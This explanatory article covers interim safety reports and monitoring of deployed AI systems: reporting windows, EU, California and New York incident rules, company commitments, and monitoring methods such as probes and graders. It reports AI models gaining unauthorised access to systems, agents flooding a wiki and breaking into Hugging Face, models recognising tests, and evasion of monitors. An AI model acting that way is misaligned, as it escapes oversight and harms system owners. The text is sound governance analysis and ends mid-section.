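# Interim safety reporting and ongoing monitoring of deployed AI systems

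## What is an interim safety report on a deployed AI system?

An interim safety report describes how safely an AI system has behaved in use, while some of the harm from that use may still be unfolding or unrecorded. Developers, regulators and outside evaluators publish such reports. Each one covers a fixed period, and its authors expect later evidence to change some of the figures. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, issues a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long.

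The vocabulary is easiest to follow with an example. Harbour is an invented chat assistant that answers questions about money, health and paperwork for anyone who signs up. The numbers in the example are also invented.

Harbour is a deployed AI system, meaning one in at least partial working use. This wording follows Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A trial with two hundred customers therefore counts as deployment, and so does use inside the company. The company's 900 employees work with a newer version of Harbour that can read and change the company's own code, and the public has no access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes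 this from development, when the tool is not yet doing any work. Internal systems often have wider permissions. For example, an internal research system might be able to run code on company servers, which a public chatbot cannot do. Outsiders also see less of internal systems, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure ways for authorities to stay aware of internal use as a research priority.

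The boundary between internal and external deployment is a little blurry. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several definitions of internal deployment. One still treats a model as internal when a few outside experts have access, while Meta's requires that the model be available only to its own personnel.

Harbour's reporting window, the fixed period whose events the report covers, is the 90 days from 1 January to 31 March 2026. The company keeps gathering evidence about that period until 20 April, the coverage date, and publishes the report on 11 May. Anything it learns between those two dates goes into the next edition.

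Real gaps are often longer. Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted. In between, on 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts. An earlier pilot report on sabotage by AI models (Anthropic, 2025) had an evidence cutoff of 20 August 2025 and a final date of 26 October, 67 days later. Late in its outside review, two newer models showed signs of recognising when someone was testing them, and the company added a footnote about this.

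Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, which for Harbour is 40 million conversations over the window. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea from epidemiology in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They explain that a bare count of incidents misleads because it depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If Harbour's incidents double, any of the three may have changed. Exposure also depends on the harm in question. A conversation about tax can't lead to a dosing error, so a report on dosing errors should count only the conversations about medicines. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask analysts to define four things before counting: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. For Harbour, analysts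 might count how many of the conversations in which a user asks about a medicine contain a dangerous dose, per 90 days.

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside its authorised limits. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites work by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which found that regulations and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether someone must have been harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged harms. Two accurate reports on the same service could therefore give very different incident totals.

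By 20 April Harbour's company has confirmed 12 incidents from the window, or 0.3 per million conversations. This estimate is provisional, meaning that the company expects to revise it. If late complaints bring the total to 18 by September, the estimated rate for January to March will rise to 0.45 per million, although nothing about those three months will have changed. Statisticians can adjust for the missing cases in advance, but even a good adjusted estimate is provisional.

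### Why tests before release cannot settle the question

Harbour's developers tested the assistant before release and described the tests and known risks in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Rao and colleagues consider such testing valuable but insufficient, partly because most of it takes place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in deployment.

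A test can also miss failures by chance. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, so a test only samples a system's behaviour. If one Harbour conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, even a perfectly realistic test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Forty million conversations should produce about 400 failures.

People find uses for a deployed AI system that its developers did not plan for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature. An advanced system's capabilities depend on its context, how people prompt it and the tools around it. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

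The system itself also changes. If Harbour gains web browsing in February, the system card no longer describes the product customers use. A system can also drift without an update, meaning that its behaviour, how it is used or who uses it changes over time. For example, if many teenagers signed up, the risks would change even though the model had not.

The tests are still necessary, because nobody should wait for evidence from use where a harm would be irreversible. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which concerned catastrophic outcomes, relied on capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring data and experience with earlier models. It left out most post-deployment evidence so that the analysis would also apply to similar later models.

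### Three delays

On 10 March a user asks Harbour whether a tax deadline applies to her, and it wrongly answers no. The deadline passes on 2 April, and she owes a penalty. She learns of the penalty from a letter on 9 June and complains to the company on 1 July.

The harm took 23 days to happen. She noticed it 68 days later and reported it 22 days after that. At the company's evidence cutoff on 20 April, the penalty already existed but nobody knew about it. The time between an event and its appearance in the data is usually called the reporting delay. Here it was 90 days, the same length as the window.

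The three delays need different remedies. Better monitoring can shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but it cannot make a tax deadline arrive sooner. Monitoring is also limited because it checks a system's output against verified correct answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to research that Rao and colleagues review. The delay in reporting depends on people and their incentives. Users may stay silent when complaining is a burden or when they do not know they can complain, and participants in NIST's workshops mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents. Legal deadlines affect this last delay, since most start once somebody knows about the problem.

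Staff can also notice something without grasping its importance. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May 2026, but that the significance of this was not conveyed to more senior staff. Companies can also disclose a problem months after fixing it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on a large body of contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic described the gap in its August report, about four months after the gap ended.

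The tax penalty also raises the question of which reporting period to count it in, because the conversation took place within Harbour's window and the harm occurred two days after the window closed. If the company counts by the date of the conversation, the penalty stays with the use that produced it, but the January-to-March figure remains open for months. If it counts by the date of the harm, the penalty moves into the next window and is divided by the wrong period's exposure. Either rule can work if the report states which one it follows.

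### Early signals and outcomes

Interim reports rely heavily on early signals because outcomes, meaning harms such as an injury or a financial loss, come in late. Early signals are events that may precede harm, such as a reply that breaks the company's own rules, a blocked request, or a near miss in which only luck or a safeguard prevented damage. Suppose Harbour's monitors quickly find 4,000 replies in the window that recommended a dose against company policy, and the company learns more slowly of two hospital admissions. Nobody can yet tell how many admissions to expect from a given number of such replies, because most users who received them may have ignored the advice, and the company may not know of other admissions.

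International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle, and the Basel II banking framework treats them as an input to risk management. The case for doing the same with AI is strong, so long as the report lists these signals separately from actual harms. For example, in their worked question on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues count conversations in which a system encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. This measures dangerous behaviour, which may or may not lead to injury or death.

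One weakness of signals is that they rise when detection improves. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and said they were not typical, so they help other companies recognise similar abuse but can't be used to estimate a rate of misuse. A lack of recorded outcomes needs equal caution. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats a harm type with no recorded incidents as "absence of evidence", since gaps in detection and reporting could explain why none were recorded.

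### Who holds the information

A report on Harbour needs facts that several parties hold. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort such information into three kinds, based on the actors in the supply chain.

- **Model integration and use**: which products build on a model, which industries take it up, the total volume of use, and use by region. The model's host, the company that runs it on its servers, usually has these figures.
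- **Application use**: what people do with a particular product, including the purpose of their requests, the tools the system calls on, and conversation logs where users consent. The application's developer usually has these.
- **Impacts and incidents**: adverse events, near misses and wider social effects. Much of this comes from observation, for instance from surveys of affected people or from incident reports.

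If Harbour runs on another company's model, the host knows the volume of traffic, Harbour's company can examine the conversations, and a hospital knows about the injury. None of them alone can tell how often a conversation about medicines ends in a hospital admission. This is why Stein and colleagues use the word "interconnected" in their title. They want the three kinds of information linked to one another and then to decisions about safeguards. They draw partly on the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population-level monitoring of drugs with observations from individual doctors and can add a warning label or withdraw a product.

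The obstacles to monitoring are considerable. Users expect privacy, and companies guard figures that would reveal market gaps to competitors. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, people can run it on their own hardware, and there may be no central host to ask. A company that must publish statistics on refused requests and closed accounts has a reason to detect less misuse. Stein and colleagues argue for a larger government role in a position paper. Their evidence comes from other industries, where they describe monitoring as at least partly effective, and they did not test their scheme on AI.

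### NIST's six categories

Rao and colleagues classify monitoring by the quality being monitored, regardless of who holds the data. They cover only the system and the components it directly interacts with, whereas Stein and colleagues also include measures such as adoption across the economy.

| Category | Guiding question, paraphrased | What it could mean for Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether tax answers are as accurate in March as in January |
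| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether users understand when to check an answer |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract other users' data |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether its handling of health data is lawful |
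| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether users give up seeing a doctor |

The categories come from practitioners and published research. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, comparing their draft with groupings that they had asked three language models to produce. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 participants, who proposed categories of their own before seeing NIST's. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme. Meanwhile the literature review grew to 87 papers. (Rao and colleagues put total attendance at over 250, though the three figures they give add up to 216.)

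Their main finding is that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" for monitoring are still at an early stage. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, uncertainty about what to measure, and no clear plan for responding when a monitor flags something odd. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the discussion.

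This is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult in 2025. It is weaker evidence of how well any given method works, because nobody compared the methods directly and the quotations come from notes, not recordings. The literature review covers only papers released by June 2025, nine months before NIST published the report in March 2026. Mengesha and colleagues, writing later in 2026, also find no validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment, but they cite Rao and colleagues for this, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

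Workshop participants left open how often to monitor, and whether monitoring should follow a schedule or be triggered by events. Harbour's company has no validated rule for choosing to report every 90 days instead of every 30 or 180. A shorter window would give earlier warning but catch fewer of the slow harms. The complaint about the tax penalty came 113 days after the conversation, so the first published figure will not include cases like it.

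## Who must report, on what, and how often?

Developers report on deployed AI systems either on a schedule or after certain events. Harbour's company reports every 90 days. An event-based rule might instead give it ten days to tell a regulator about a death. Most current schemes use both kinds of reporting, but they differ in which events count, who sees the reports and how freely a company can choose its own dates.

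Scheduled reports are slow to reveal incidents. Suppose the internal version of Harbour deletes some of the company's code without permission on 3 January. If the company reports only on a schedule, outsiders learn of this on 11 May, 128 days later. Reports triggered by events, on the other hand, miss gradual changes. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers about tax from 4% to 7%, and a tenth of the 40 million conversations concern tax. That makes 120,000 extra conversations with a wrong answer, but no single one looks worth reporting. The company can see the change only by comparing one quarter with another, and a reporting schedule makes someone responsible for doing so.

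A triggered report also depends on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it with the AI system and deciding that it is serious enough to report. Each report describes one event and usually gives no figure for exposure.

### The EU's code for the most advanced models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. One chapter of the code, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those at or beyond the capabilities of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training could take in hundreds of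 models within a few years.

A company that signs the Code agrees to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, and in some cases to national authorities. The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model led to, directly or indirectly:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.
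- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, while the root cause can come in a later report. The company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

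Suppose Harbour's company had trained an advanced model of its own and signed the Code. A user dies on 5 February after following Harbour's advice on a dose, and his family writes to the company on 2 April. The initial report is due by 12 April, 66 days after the death, and the first intermediate report by 10 May. If the company resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. Even if the company met every deadline, its own quarterly report on 11 May would come out during the investigation.

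An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company largely determines when the 60 days begin. The Code sets no overall time limit, although updates continue every four weeks in the meantime. A company may also add similar incidents to its report on the first one, so there may be fewer reports than incidents.

Under the Code, companies agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report them. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, explains that companies have to collect information before anything goes wrong because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*,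 the Commission has also published a reporting template, which should make reports from different companies easier to compare.

Under the Code, a company writes a Model Report before releasing a model, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, it also sends the AI Office an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an existing reference model.

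A model's users can change even if the model doesn't, for example if teenagers took to Harbour, and the reporting schedule might not require an update. A separate rule requires one when something materially undermines the company's case for safety, such as a change in use, a serious incident or a near miss. That rule works only if the company notices the change, whereas a scheduled update could have revealed a change it had missed.

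Little of this reaches the public. The AI Office gets the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a lift. A general chat assistant like Harbour would usually fall outside this group. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to a national market authority. The deadline is 15 days in most cases, ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.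 The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

The starting date of these duties is a little confusing because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026) reports that the amendment delays key obligations for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). In the regulation's recitals, the European Parliament and Council say that late technical standards and late preparations by national governments made compliance harder than expected.

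The delay does not seem to cover the reporting duties, at least for some systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable from 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The Commission's original proposal postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the two articles are in Chapter IX. On this reading, a manufacturer has to start reporting incidents two years before it has to meet the design requirements.

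The article that classifies a system as high-risk is also in the postponed part, so a manufacturer could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. The database contains only a short secondary summary, which can't settle the question, but a cautious manufacturer would report.

What companies monitor may also vary more than the Act's drafters intended. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission proposed to drop the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan. Companies could then choose their own formats, which would save them work but make their results harder to compare.

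### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

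- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
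- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In California, deception is the only case a developer must report even if no one was harmed. The state's thresholds are much higher than the EU's. The death from Harbour's dosing advice would have to be reported to the AI Office within ten days, but it would probably not be reportable in California, because a wrong answer to a question is not a loss of control.

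A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but doesn't have to, so errors in the first report could go uncorrected. The EU's Code, by contrast, calls for follow-up reports.

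California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This partly makes up for the statute's narrow definition of deployment, which covers only models that a developer makes available to others. A developer may replace the three-month period with another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

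These reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. Only a handful of companies are large enough to matter here, so if they report two incidents in a year, officials will struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which companies were involved.

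ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It opposed using the law as a national model, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses, but the law's text largely supports its objection. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send and may review reports from members of the public. These provisions don't give officials routine access to a company's own logs. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

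New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* on Mondaq (2026). The 72 hours do not include the time companies take to make that determination, so the shorter deadline will help only if they make it promptly.

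### What companies have promised

Anthropic's own policy sets the interval of three to six months between its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, each report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic may add information from after that date but does not promise that it will be complete.

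Anthropic's reports must cover every model publicly deployed on the coverage date. They must also cover an internal model if, by the time of publication, the company has concluded that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Only risks from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and from automated research count for this purpose. Any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. The reports can omit less powerful internal tools, even if many employees use them.

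Anthropic also promises a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or when it decides that an internal model poses significantly higher risks of the kinds just described. In the second case, the analysis is due within 30 days of the decision. Both triggers concern what a model can do, and no clause requires an extra report because a model has caused an incident.

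The August 2026 Risk Report used the full 30 days allowed between its coverage date and publication. If Anthropic publishes the next one six months later, an incident on 16 July, the day after the August report's coverage date, might not appear in a Risk Report for 213 days. The company can disclose incidents sooner, as it did with three in July.

According to the changelog, Anthropic introduced the coverage date because it wanted reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, and because staff had found it hard to include very recent changes at short notice. An earlier episode supports this reasoning. Anthropic (2026) admits in its online policy history that in 2024 it finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. This is some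 of the little practical evidence on how often to report, although it concerns tests, not reports on use, and comes from a company that benefits from fewer deadlines.

Outsiders have limited ways to check the reports. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report both covers models that pass its threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request one. Anthropic must say when it has redacted a report, and it shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It also plans to have outsiders check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, assessed an earlier version of the rules in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the new reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they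 still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic can also change the rules if its board approves, and it records the changes publicly. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

OpenAI's commitments are closer to legal requirements than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI could be breaking the law if it ignored this one. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and deals with California's definitions in separate documents, so its promise to publish Risk Reports probably has weaker legal backing.

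OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have "not materially changed". The Code's exemption is narrower because it also requires that the model's tendencies and means of acting have not changed. An agent that gained access to customers' email could do far more damage with the same capabilities. But OpenAI also says it will update a report when changes in use or integration materially increase risk, and its full framework may follow the Code more closely than the summary does. The company sets no incident deadlines of its own. Staff investigate a possible incident, decide whether any law makes it reportable and then work to the legal deadline.

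### How medicines do it

Drug regulators have long required both scheduled reports and reports triggered by specific events. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, publishes the main international format for scheduled reports. Its guideline E2C(R2), *Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report* (2012), calls for companies to review everything they know about a medicine's benefits and risks at regular intervals. In the EU, companies usually report more often on newer medicines, with reports due every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two and every three years after that.

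Each report has a data lock point, the equivalent of a coverage date. A drug company has 70 days after that date to submit the report if it covers a year or less, and 90 days if it covers longer. Important information that arrives after the lock point goes in a separate section, so the company can include it without redoing the analysis.

The most useful feature of the format is that companies show interval data, from the latest period, next to cumulative data, from the whole life of the product. Harbour's first report gave 12 incidents in 40 million conversations, or 0.30 per million. Suppose that by the next coverage date the company has confirmed 15 incidents among 50 million conversations from April to June, again 0.30 per million, and has received four late complaints about January to March. If the second report covers only the new quarter, the rate will seem unchanged. The cumulative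 figure is 31 incidents in 90 million conversations, or 0.34 per million, so readers can see that the first estimate was too low.

None of the AI schemes requires this pairing. California's annual report will cover only the incidents that officials have reviewed since the last one. The Code calls for a log of changes to each Model Report, and Anthropic has to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its previous report, but neither requirement includes a running total of incidents.

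The comparison with medicines has limits. A tablet sold in March has the same ingredients as one sold in January, but Harbour's company may have replaced the model twice in that time. A cumulative rate for Harbour would combine different products, so the company would also have to give figures for each version. Drug companies can estimate exposure from sales, but AI companies have no equally simple measure.

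Drug companies still send urgent reports between the periodic ones. In the EU, they must report suspected serious reactions within 15 days, and non-serious ones that occur in the EU within 90 days. The non-serious reports give regulators a record of minor problems that may form a pattern. The AI rules mostly don't provide such a record.

| Who reports | Trigger or period | Deadline | Who sees it |
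|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the EU Code | Serious incident | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Signatories of the EU Code | Every six months for the most capable models, or when the safety case weakens | Within five business days of approving the update | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
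| Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities |
| Frontier developers in California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | State authorities, in confidence |
| Large frontier developers in California | Risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule | End of each period | State authorities, in confidence |
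| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 2027 | 1 January 2027 for the first report | Legislature and governor, without company names |
| Large developers in New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Anthropic | Every three to six months | 30 days after the coverage date | Public, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Decision every six months on updating the Model Report | None stated | Mainly regulators; system cards are public |
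| Drug companies | Periodic, more often for new medicines | 70 or 90 days after the data lock point | Regulators |

### What no rule clearly covers

In 2026, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company treated this as misalignment, meaning the agents behaved in ways their developers did not intend. It handled a separate break-in by its models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a conventional security incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before it became public.

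OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which sets deadlines, but acknowledged that the wiki episode fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. No one died or fell ill, and any property damage was slight. Whether there was a serious cybersecurity breach depends on how the agents gained access and what the wiki's owner allowed, including whether anyone could post or the agents had to defeat the site's controls.

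The Code defines near misses as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company may have to update its Model Report because of near misses, and when it reports a serious incident it must include any connected pattern of them. A near miss on its own has no reporting deadline. California's rule on deception does not clearly apply either. The agents would have had to deceive OpenAI to escape its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and posting on an abandoned wiki falls some way short of that.

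Large numbers of small harms can also go unreported. Suppose Harbour's mistake about the tax deadline cost 10,000 people €150 each, or €1.5 million in total. No individual loss would count as serious harm to property on an ordinary reading, and the Code does not explain when to add small losses together. Harbour's company might have no duty to report in any case. If the company builds on another developer's model, the frontier rules fall mainly on that developer, which may never hear about the penalties.

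Regulators have good reasons not to demand an urgent report on every odd behavior. AI agents constantly do unexpected things, and officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. A vague duty to report misalignment would also reward companies that define the word narrowly. OpenAI has promised its own framework for such disclosures, but a voluntary framework leaves that incentive in place.

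Scheduled reports suit minor misbehaviour better. A company could report every quarter how many times its agents exceeded their permissions, how many agent runs it examined, and how many of the cases it had found only after the previous report. Officials could see whether the rate was rising without having to respond to each episode. Companies would still report urgently when agents had reached other people's systems or were still active. Under this system, the wiki episode would have appeared in a quarterly count even if everyone at OpenAI had considered it harmless.

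## How are deployed AI systems monitored?

Harbour's company learned about the tax penalty from a complaint, 113 days after the conversation. To find problems sooner, it has to look at how people use the assistant, but its staff can't read 40 million conversations. At a minute each, reading them would take more than 300 people a full year. Companies therefore use software to pick out the conversations worth reading, and another AI model often does most of the reading.

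The monitored share is the part of a system's use that a monitor examines. It can be close to 100% for agents that a company's own staff use, and zero for a model that someone outside the company runs on a laptop. The main monitoring methods also differ in the data they need and the failures they tend to miss.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling with graders | Conversations chosen by chance | An estimated rate | Rare failures |
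| Cheap filters before costly ones | All traffic, if possible | A short list of suspicious cases | Whatever the cheapest filter lets through |
| Privacy-preserving clustering | Summaries of conversations | Groups of similar uses | Single cases and small groups |
| Search for falling sentiment | Conversations in which users become unhappy | New kinds of failure | Harm that users don't notice |
| User reports and threat intelligence | Complaints, tips and traces of abuse | Individual cases | People who stay silent |
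| Replay | Old conversations and a new model | A forecast of failure rates | New users and new uses |
| Outside testing | The same questions, asked repeatedly | Evidence that behaviour has changed | The reason for the change |
| Monitoring of whole agent runs | An agent's actions and reasoning | Alerts and pauses | Runs that no monitor covers |

### Random samples and automated graders

Harbour's company could draw 20,000 of the quarter's conversations at random and give them to a grader, a language model with written instructions for spotting bad answers. Staff would then check a few hundred of the grader's verdicts. They need to include some conversations that the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal its false alarms but not its misses.

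Every conversation is equally likely to be sampled, so the result applies to the whole service. Suppose a tenth of conversations are about tax and 4% of those contain a wrong answer. The sample should then include about 80 of these wrong answers, which implies 160,000 across the service over the quarter, give or take about 35,000.

Like a test before release, a random sample can easily miss rare failures. A sample of 20,000 conversations would probably include none of the 400 serious failures expected in the quarter. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would also produce about 200 false alarms in that sample, so analysts have to correct for the grader's errors before they publish a failure rate.

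### Cheap filters before costly ones

To catch rare failures, a company has to examine most of its traffic, which is practical only if most of the checks use very little compute. One such check is an activation probe, a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe needs little extra compute because the model has already produced these numbers. A language model then examines suspicious-looking conversations more closely, and people review the worst ones.

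Suppose Harbour's company trained its own model and attached a probe that flags 1% of conversations, or 400,000, including 360 of the quarter's 400 serious failures. The other 40 are among the 39.6 million unflagged conversations, where no later stage can find them. The company could also send a random 5% of the unflagged conversations to the language model. That would add almost 2 million readings, five times as many as the probe flagged, and would find about two of the 40 missing failures. Estimating the total from so few is risky, because by chance the company might find none, or find four and conclude that the probe had missed 80. Even so, the sample would give the company some idea of what the probe misses.

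*AI safety at the frontier*, a roundup of research papers from January 2026, compared cascades of this sort from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's system examines a user's message together with the model's reply, and looks for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It did well when testers attacked it. Google DeepMind's system examines only the user's input and targets help with cyberattacks, which the roundup describes as a harder problem. Known techniques for getting around safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method the company tried. Both systems are meant to catch people misusing a model, and neither paper covers a model that has learned during training to avoid setting off a probe.

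### Grouping conversations without reading them

Filters find problems that somebody has already described. Companies also want to know what people use a system for, preferably without employees reading private messages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for doing this with conversations on Claude. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations, and the model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups, arranged from broad themes down to narrow ones.

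The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic's safety staff also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search rankings. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a filter that examined conversations one at a time would probably have missed the network. Anthropic later applied a similar idea to agents that operate a computer, summarising each interaction and then summarising the summaries.

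Clio's privacy protection is also its main weakness for safety monitoring. If three Harbour users ask about a lethal combination of medicines, their conversations may form a group too small for Clio to show. The summarising model can also leave out the detail that mattered, for example by describing a wrong dose as "advice on painkillers". Clio is suited to tracking common uses and how they change, so Harbour's company could use it to notice that teenagers had started signing up, but it would be a poor way to count hospital admissions.

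### Falling sentiment as a clue

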